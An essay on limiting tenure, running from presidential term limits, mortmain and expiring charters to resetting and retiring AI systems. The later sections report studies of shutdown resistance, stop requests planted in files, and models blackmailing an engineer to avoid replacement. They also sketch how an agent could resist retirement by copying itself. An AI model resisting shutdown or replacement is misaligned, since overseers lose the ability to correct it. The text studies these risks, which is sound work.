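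At first, only custom limited how long a US president could serve. George Washington retired after two terms, and his successors followed his example until Franklin Roosevelt won a third election in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. He died in office in April 1945. Voters could have enforced the custom but chose not to, and in 1951 the Twenty-Second Amendment removed that choice by barring anyone from being elected president more than twice.

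Even a term limit that some rulers evade can shorten careers considerably. Suppose that without a limit rulers would last 12 years on average, with the same risk of losing power every year. A ten-year limit that nobody could evade would reduce the average to about 6.8 years. If a third of those who reached the limit tried to overstay and two thirds of them succeeded, the average would be about 7.9 years. But roughly one ruler in ten would get past the limit and serve for 22 years on average, and this group would probably include the rulers with the most accumulated power.

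A limit on individuals may also leave their organisation's power intact. Mexican presidents after Cárdenas each served a single six-year term, but their party, the PRI, stayed in power until 2000. In the simple model, a term limit caps *T*, the length of a career, but does not reduce *f*, the share passed on.

### Landowners who never died

The Church rarely gave up land. This cost medieval lords money, because much of their income came from their tenants' deaths. When a tenant who held land in return for a knight's service died, his adult heir paid the lord a sum called a relief, normally £5 for each knight's holding. If the heir was a boy, the lord could sell the right to arrange his marriage, and took the profits of the land until the boy turned 21. If there was no heir, the land returned to the lord.

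A lord collected payments when a tenant died, came of age or married. An abbey did none of these things, so once a tenant gave it his land, the lord lost the payments for good. Some tenants gave land to an abbey and took it back as the abbey's tenants so that their lord would lose his rights over it. Lawyers called an abbey's ownership of land mortmain, or "dead hand".

Edward I's Statute of Mortmain (1279) forbade transfers of land to religious bodies. If someone made one, his lord had a year to seize the land. If the lord did nothing, the next lord above him had six months to act, and if no lord did, the king could take it. The people who would lose money from a breach therefore had the right to enforce the law.

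But the king could grant exceptions, and he and his successors were soon selling licences. The Church kept acquiring land, but more slowly and at a price. Donors also got around the statute by giving land to a few individuals who held it for an abbey's benefit. Parliament closed this gap in 1391 and extended the ban to guilds and towns, which also outlived their members.

French lords could require a religious house to name a "living and dying man" for its land. He was an ordinary person, often a monk, and when he died the house had to make a payment as though he had been the tenant. This restored the income the lord had lost because the house itself never died.

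The English monasteries, like many dictators, lost their power to a stronger rival rather than to any of these rules. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their property.

### Property that obeys the dead

A rich man can also try to control his property long after his death by deciding who may own it and on what conditions. English courts developed the rule against perpetuities to limit this, starting with the Duke of Norfolk's Case in 1682. Under the traditional rule, a gift that takes effect in the future is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift was made.

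Suppose a man with young grandchildren leaves his estate "to my first grandchild to reach the age of 25". The gift is void because another grandchild could be born after his death, and everyone who was alive when he died could die soon after that birth. The new grandchild could then be the first to reach 25, more than 21 years after those deaths. If the will says 21 instead of 25, the gift is valid, since all of his grandchildren must reach that age, or die, within 21 years of their parents' deaths.

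The rule against perpetuities used human lives to limit how long a trust could last, so lawyers chose lives that were likely to be long. They wrote trusts to last until 21 years after the death of the last of Queen Victoria's descendants alive when the trust was made, so a trust could last about a century. In 2010, England replaced this measure with a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts. South Dakota had already abolished its rule in 1983, and other American states did the same to attract trust business.

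A trust can accumulate wealth as well as preserve it. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about £600,000 to grow untouched until the last of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living had died. The last of them died in 1856. At 5% a year, the fund would have reached about £10.7 million by then. The prospect alarmed Parliament, which passed a law in 1800 to restrict such schemes. The law didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, which his family fought over in court for decades. By the end, legal costs and poor management had left the fortune little larger than when he died.

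### Charters with an end date

Unlike a merchant or a monastery, an early trading company could keep both its capital and its privileges as its members came and went. Governments often gave these companies charters that expired. The English East India Company received a 15-year charter in 1600, and its Dutch rival received a 21-year charter in 1602. From 1793, Parliament renewed the English company's charter for 20 years at a time and removed some of its privileges at each renewal. The company lost its monopoly of most trade with India in 1813 and had to stop trading altogether in 1833.

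Opponents of a chartered company can win by blocking a vote to renew its charter, whereas opponents of a president who overstays his term have to organise to stop him. In 1791 Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States for 20 years. Its renewal failed in 1811 when the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate by voting against it. Congress created a second bank in 1816, again for 20 years. President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832, and its federal charter expired in 1836. The bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter, without its national privileges, and failed in 1841.

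Governments can also end up selling renewals, as the Crown sold exemptions from the Statute of Mortmain. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, repeatedly got its charter renewed by lending the government money on favourable terms. During the nineteenth century, governments increasingly let people form companies by registration, with no end date. Most companies now end because of competitors, creditors or takeovers.

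### What the limits cost

Tenure limits remove experienced people from office, which hurt Rome most when it was losing a war. In 217 BC, after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene, the Romans suspended their rules against the quick re-election of consuls until the war in Italy was over. Fabius Maximus, the general who wore Hannibal down by avoiding battle, was consul three more times. The exception made military sense, but each exception for a good general makes it easier for a bad one to request one.

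Someone who expects to leave soon may also take what he can. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit steals everything and moves on, so his victims stop producing anything worth stealing. If he settles down and takes a regular share as tax, he gains from keeping other thieves away and leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. Olson writes that the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily in the 1920s, but they seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

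A settled ruler may even build roads. If he receives a third of any increase in the country's income, he profits whenever a coin spent on roads raises that income by more than three coins. But his incentives depend on how long he expects to stay. Suppose a farm is worth 100 coins and pays him 5 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for 30 years, he will collect 150 coins by leaving the farmer alone. If he expects to rule for only 8 years, he will collect 40, so he gains more by seizing the farm and selling it. Taxing the farm brings in more than seizing it only if he rules for over 20 years, which is longer than most term limits allow.

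A president limited to two terms has a reason to seize property while he can, but many don't because courts, legislatures and voters can stop them. Olson argues that a lasting democracy needs the same conditions as secure property. Term limits therefore do the least harm in the countries where they are easiest to enforce. Where nobody can restrain the ruler, a limit that he expects to obey might encourage him to steal faster.

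In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that a stationary bandit is much better than a roving one. He objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business, and points to Stalin and Mao, who were secure in power yet starved the people they taxed. Expecting a long tenure may also give a ruler a reason to keep his country poor, if he fears that a prosperous middle class would demand a share of power.

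Old dictators provide a test of Olson's argument, since they have few years left to rule even without a legal limit. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011) model a dictator who spreads his country's resources over the years he expects to rule. When his risk of death or overthrow rises, he leaves less for the future and growth falls. They found the predicted decline in data on dictators from 116 countries. The economist Christian Bjørnskov says in Børsen's *Gamle diktatorer viser os, hvorfor gamle topchefer og politikere kan ende med* (2021) that yearly growth is typically about one percentage point lower when a dictator is 70 than when he was 60.

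The statistical model compares each dictator with himself at different ages and adjusts for conditions in each calendar year, so that differences between countries aren't mistaken for effects of age. But because a dictator ages one year every calendar year, the model can't detect a steady decline with age, only one that is faster at some ages than at others. A fall in growth could also come from failing energy or judgement instead of a shorter time horizon.

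If a short time horizon is the cause, compulsory retirement would only move the problem to an earlier age. A leader who must retire at 68 has as little time left in office at 65 as a leader who is dying. A successor he cares about could lengthen his horizon, and Bjørnskov suggests that monarchies and family firms suffer less from ageing leaders for this reason. A lasting party might do the same for a president with a fixed term, but not reliably. On 1 September 1982, three months before his single term ended, Mexico's president, José López Portillo, nationalised the country's private banks. Mexico was in a debt crisis and he had other motives, but his party had to govern with the consequences for another 18 years.

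## The view that resets and retirement can restore the limit for AI

Term limits on people usually fail at the point where someone has to make the office-holder leave. An AI system's operator, the person or organisation that runs it, can end its tenure by stopping a program. The operator can set the date years ahead and needs no soldiers, crowds or court ruling to enforce it.

Resetting or retiring an AI system also loses less than dismissing a person. A ministry that dismisses its head of purchasing loses everything she knows about the job, and it can't make her forget which suppliers owe her favours. An AI model keeps its general skills in its weights, so clearing its notes removes only what the system picked up at work, and the ministry can keep the useful part, such as the price list. If a replacement does badly, the operator can restart the old model, whereas a dead ruler can't be brought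 back.

On this view, retirement could be a better limit than death. Death often ended a person's power only after decades, whereas an operator can retire an AI system after a day or a year. But this works only if the operator controls every computer that holds a copy of the system and the system doesn't resist. Two proposals for preventing resistance are to give AI systems only short tasks and to train them not to care how long they run.

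### Tasks that end

The engineer Eric Drexler made the case for short tasks. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". Salib starts from the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses the idea of bounded tasks to reply that this argument holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation software has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, so surviving until tomorrow would not help it achieve that goal, however intelligent it became.

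A task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow goal. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that playing the best possible game of chess could involve turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler thinks nearly all practical work, including the development of new AI systems, can have limits on time and resources.

He also suggests using fixed copies of a system that keep no memory from one problem to the next. Each copy would get only the information its task required. Systems with different training could propose answers and criticise one another's. A single honest critic could expose a plot.

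Some work is hard to divide this way. An agent that negotiates a five-year contract for hospital scanners has to remember what each side promised last month. If notes pass from one short task to the next, the whole process can accumulate power even though no part of it lasts more than an hour.

Drexler accepts that an economy of AI services would tend to preserve itself, since people keep software that is useful. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", a word for the way plants grow towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. But a ministry that could not manage without these services would depend on them just as much whether or not they had a will.

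### Agents that don't care when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a proposal for systems that do pursue long-term goals. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier proposals. One was to give an agent a goal with a time limit, so that it would prefer to stop after a while. Another was to give an agent the goal of stopping, with useful work as the only way to reach it.

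*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes training an agent to have preferences between careers of the same length but none between careers of different lengths. An agent that wants paper clips would prefer a two-day career that produces five clips to one that produces four, but would have no preference between either of these and a ten-day career that produces a million. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

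With some further conditions, he proves that such an agent ranks its options by

U(X) = Σ u(X | l),

where *l* runs over the possible lengths of its career and u(X | l) is the value the agent expects from option X if its career lasts that long. An ordinary goal-seeking agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Thornley's agent leaves the probabilities out, so it has no reason to pay anything to change them. He calls such an agent neutral.

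Neutral agents can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent whose goal is to fill its user's bank account can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. The chance of shutdown at the next step is 99% after theft and 1% after honest work. If the agent keeps running, it earns another $100. An ordinary agent with the same goal would expect about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals, because theft yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

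A politician who wants to keep his job has a reason to behave, but a neutral agent lacks that reason. Thornley answers that a neutral agent won't resist correction, so its operator can stop it and retrain it to place no value on stolen money. Honest work is then worth $1 more to the agent than stealing in both cases.

A neutral agent might also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a further $3 is available, and the operator will probably stop the agent early if the money is available. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the shutdown in that case. In Thornley's example, this raises the agent's expected earnings if it runs to the end from $2.50 to about $3.33. He thinks such schemes are unlikely to cause serious trouble, because building the robot would use up resources.

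Neutrality removes a reason for an agent to resist retirement, but it doesn't stop the agent from gathering money and allies while it runs, and someone still has to retire it.

### Training for neutrality

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues developed a way to train such agents and tried it on simple ones in a single small grid. Cullen and colleagues then used more advanced agents and many more grids. The agent moves around a grid of up to 25 squares, collecting coins. The game ends after a set number of moves, but one square has a button that delays the end.

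The agent plays 32 games in a row on the same grid and can't remember how long the earlier ones lasted. Its reward for a coin in game number *i* is

0.9^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here *a* is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *c* is the coin's value, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length. If there are two lengths and the agent presses the button every time, its reward in the last game is about a fifth of the normal amount. If it has chosen each length equally often, it gets the normal reward. Without a memory it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to press the button at random half the time.

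On grids they had not seen before, the trained agents collected about three quarters of the coin value available in the time they had chosen. That was 11% or 18% more than agents with ordinary training, depending on the training method. Their neutrality scores were 0.75 and 0.77, where 1 means choosing each length of time equally often. A language model that answered multiple-choice versions of the game collected everything available and scored 0.96 for neutrality. The method works on toy problems, but a model that is neutral in a coin game might behave differently when a ministry is about to replace it.

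Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality could make an agent give up a great deal. If pressing the button lets an agent collect a hundred coins instead of one, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time. He compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who notes that he will wish he had kept his money whether or not he goes to jail.

Thornley expects the random choices to matter mainly in training. In the real world, an agent can rarely be certain how long it will run, so it would rank its options by the formula instead of choosing at random. It would still pass up gains that only a longer career could bring, which is part of the purpose for someone who wants to limit accumulated power.

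### Do current models stop when asked?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven recent models would stop in the middle of a task. They cut off recordings of programming work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

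Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without the signature check. Separately, they hid false stop requests in files that the models read as part of their work. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
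| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If a model stops for anyone, outsiders can retire it. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request to stop, but it also obeyed most of the false ones. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a false request. Without the signature check, it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests, but with the check it obeyed all of them.

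The models' reasons for continuing were mostly about the work or the request. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the responses that did not comply described the request as suspicious, and 22% gave priority to the task. In another set of tasks, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but still asked for a delay because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. An operator could avoid some of this by retiring systems between tasks.

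These tests measure cooperation. An operator who controls the computers can shut the model down whatever it replies, so a refusal matters most when the model can also act to keep itself running.

### Why a reset is not a succession

When Stalin died, his knowledge of his colleagues' weaknesses was lost, and they no longer had to fear him. His successors also wanted different things, so they released prisoners he would have kept. If someone could instead have reset Stalin's mind every January to its state in 1929, he would have kept forgetting his newest enemies but would still have wanted the same things.

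A reset also limits an AI system only partly, because it clears the system's notes but leaves its original aims in the weights. Human succession usually preserved offices and wealth better than aims, whereas a reset preserves aims almost perfectly.

For this reason, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* recommends frequent AI resets for an institution that never wants its values to change. A system that often returns to a well-tested state has less time to stray from it, and testers need to check its behaviour only over short periods. If the testers see something that might shift their own goals, a few unaffected ones can raise the alarm and have the rest reset too. The same yearly reset could therefore keep an AI system from becoming powerful or keep a dictator's AI police loyal for centuries.

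In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation with better ideas replaces them. He suggests that moral progress may also need new minds that start without too much pressure to share their elders' views. A world that relies on resets might lose this source of progress, because a reset system is not a new generation. A model trained from scratch by different people comes closer, though its developers could still train it to hold the old model's views.

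Whether this is a fault depends on the danger. Resets undo *value drift*, so they help if the danger is that a well-behaved system will slowly go wrong, but not if its original aims were wrong or will be wrong for the world of 2060.

### A ministry's purchasing agent

Suppose a health ministry gives its purchasing to an AI agent. Three years later, the agent has files on 900 suppliers, including the lowest price each has ever accepted. The largest contract it can sign has risen from $50,000 to $5 million. Only eight of the 60 people who used to do the work are left.

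The agent also gives too little weight to the cost of repairs, because its developer rewarded it for low prices in training. It has bought most of the ministry's scanners from one firm whose machines are cheap and break down often, and it has written itself a note to ask that firm first.

| Measure | Knowledge from the job | Permissions and accounts | Others' dependence | Aims | Copies elsewhere |
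|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing each session | Lost, except what the agent saved in files | Unchanged | Can keep growing | Same | Unaffected |
| Wiping memory yearly | Lost once a year | Unchanged unless the ministry cancels them | Can keep growing | Same, without any drift that came from the notes | Unaffected, including any backups of the notes |
| New version from the same developer | Passes on if the ministry keeps the notes | Usually pass on | Passes on | Often similar | The developer may keep the old weights |
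| Independently trained model | Passes on if the ministry keeps the notes | The ministry can cancel or reissue them | Ends for the old model but not for AI in general | Most likely to differ | The old developer may keep the old weights |
| Deletion | The notes survive until someone erases them | Stay valid until someone cancels them | Remains, so purchasing may stop | Gone, except for traits in models trained on its text | None, if the deletion is complete |

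Clearing each session would hardly affect this agent, because its files and its signing limit would remain. Wiping its memory would remove the note about the scanner firm, but the fault that led to the note is in the weights. The agent would choose the same firm from the next set of bids for its low price and probably write the note again.

A memory wipe also leaves the $5 million limit and the 52 missing staff unchanged. Suppose the agent's power grows by about 5% a year, with 2% from knowledge and 3% from permissions and the ministry's dependence on it. If a yearly wipe removes only the gains from knowledge, it slows the growth to 3% a year but doesn't cap it. After 20 years, the agent's power has multiplied by about 1.8, compared with 2.65 without the wipes.

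Changing the model may remove the fault. Suppose a new version from the same developer has a 90% chance of sharing it, and a model trained independently by another developer has a 30% chance. The chance that every model so far has had the fault is 100% with resets alone, 59% after five changes with the same developer, and about 0.2% after five changes with a new developer each time.

These percentages are invented, and real models are less independent than the calculation assumes, because developers train on much of the same text and some train on the output of one another's models. But their models clearly differ in some relevant ways. In Biyani and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tests, non-compliance without the signature check ranged from 3.7% to 47.5%. A different model could also be worse, which was a risk with human successors too, as when Stalin took power after Lenin's death.

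Deleting the weights is the most final measure, but the ministry probably can't do it, because the developer holds them and has other customers who use them. If the model is open-weight, anyone may have a copy. The agent's passwords would also still work after deletion unless someone cancelled them, so another program could use them.

The ministry would have to combine several measures to get something closer to a succession. It could switch to an independently trained model every few years and give the new agent the price list but not the old agent's advice. The new agent would start with a $50,000 limit and have to earn a higher one. The ministry would also need enough staff to buy medicines without the agent, and it could check that they still know how by switching the agent off for two weeks a year.

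### When the operator doesn't want to let go

The ministry may not want to do any of this. If the agent saves it $40 million a year and those savings fall by 10% for three months after each memory wipe, a wipe costs $1 million. Changing the model might cost $8 million, with savings halved for three months and $3 million spent on testing. A minister with a tight budget would be tempted to put off the change until next year. Each delay could look as sensible as the Romans' decision to extend a general's command in the middle of a siege, and the ministry might depend more on the agent by the time the question came up again.

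One answer is to make retirement the default. The agent's permission to sign contracts could expire after three years unless a body outside the ministry voted to renew it, much as the early trading companies' charters expired unless renewed. The ministry could also make the switch less disruptive by running the new model beside the old one for a few months and comparing their decisions before the new one takes over.

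For now, developers retire many models whether or not customers agree, because better ones keep arriving. Developers would have less reason to do this if progress slowed. Rivalry between states could also discourage retirement. A government might reset its purchasing agent every year but refuse to reset the system that runs its air defences if an enemy was keeping an experienced one.

### The owner is not reset

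A reset takes power from the AI system and gives some of it to whoever orders the reset. China's emperors gained power in a similar way when they moved magistrates from province to province. A minister who wants contracts to go to his friends might welcome a purchasing agent whose memory is erased every year, because it wouldn't remember anything suspicious about earlier contracts. A human head of purchasing who noticed something odd about last year's contracts could refuse to sign the next one or tell a newspaper.

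The danger is greater for a government that runs on AI staff. Caplan thinks senior communists lost faith in their system after learning about freer countries. If a ruler reset his AI officials every night, they would have little time to lose faith in the same way. MacAskill adds that people may one day be able to lock in their own beliefs too. A ruler who made his faith in his ideology permanent would never doubt it, and neither would his staff.

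Supporters can reply that resets are meant to limit AI systems, and that elections, courts and term limits exist to restrain the systems' owners. That is fair, but those limits often fail, and an owner whose staff never object is harder to remove.

A better reply is that the owner should not control the resets. An audit office could keep a full record of the agent's decisions that neither the agent nor the minister could change. The agent would start each year without its notes, but the auditors would still know about the scanners. Another body could choose the saved state the agent returns to, because anyone who can alter that state can change the agent's aims in every later year. This works only if the minister can't dismiss the auditors.

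### Systems that expect retirement

An AI system that pursues long-term aims may try to prevent its retirement if it knows that one is planned. It could make itself hard to replace, leave instructions for later systems or copy itself somewhere else.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) tested this on 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, gave it a harmless business goal, and let it read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. In some versions, the company planned to replace the model with an updated one, and in others it was changing direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal.

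beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reprints the study's highlights, reports that models from every developer turned against the company in at least some cases when that was their only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes an earlier test from Anthropic's own report on Claude 4. Emails implied that an engineer was about to replace Claude Opus 4 and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail him by threatening to reveal it.

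Such contrived scenarios are only weak evidence of what models would do in an ordinary retirement. Biyani and colleagues' results for later models aren't directly comparable, because their stop requests didn't mention replacement.

In another experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the avoidance rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

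A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found evidence against self-preservation as the cause. They tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told that the purpose was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. That information should have made a system trying to survive resist harder.

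Thorstad concludes that such experiments don't yet support the fear that future systems would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which people use to argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem describes what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values, which reveals little about what it will do with the values it has.

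Even if resistance is rare, the way an operator schedules retirement affects a system's incentives. If an agent behaves well only because it might otherwise lose its job, it has no reason to behave well on a day it knows is its last. The operator could choose the date at random instead. With a 2% chance of retirement each week, a career would last 50 weeks on average, and the agent would never know in advance which week was its last. Random retirement wouldn't deter a neutral agent, which ignores the chance of shutdown, but a neutral agent would have no reason to resist retirement either.

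How a system is retired may matter more than when. An agent with long-term aims loses little from a memory wipe, because the restarted system has the same aims. It loses much more if an independently trained model takes over its accounts and uses them for something else. So the measures that do most to prevent aims from persisting also give a system the strongest reason to resist, unless its developers have trained it to accept a successor that doesn't share its aims. An agent with Thornley's neutrality about when it stops could still try to influence what replaces it. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when the emails implied that its replacement did not share its values.
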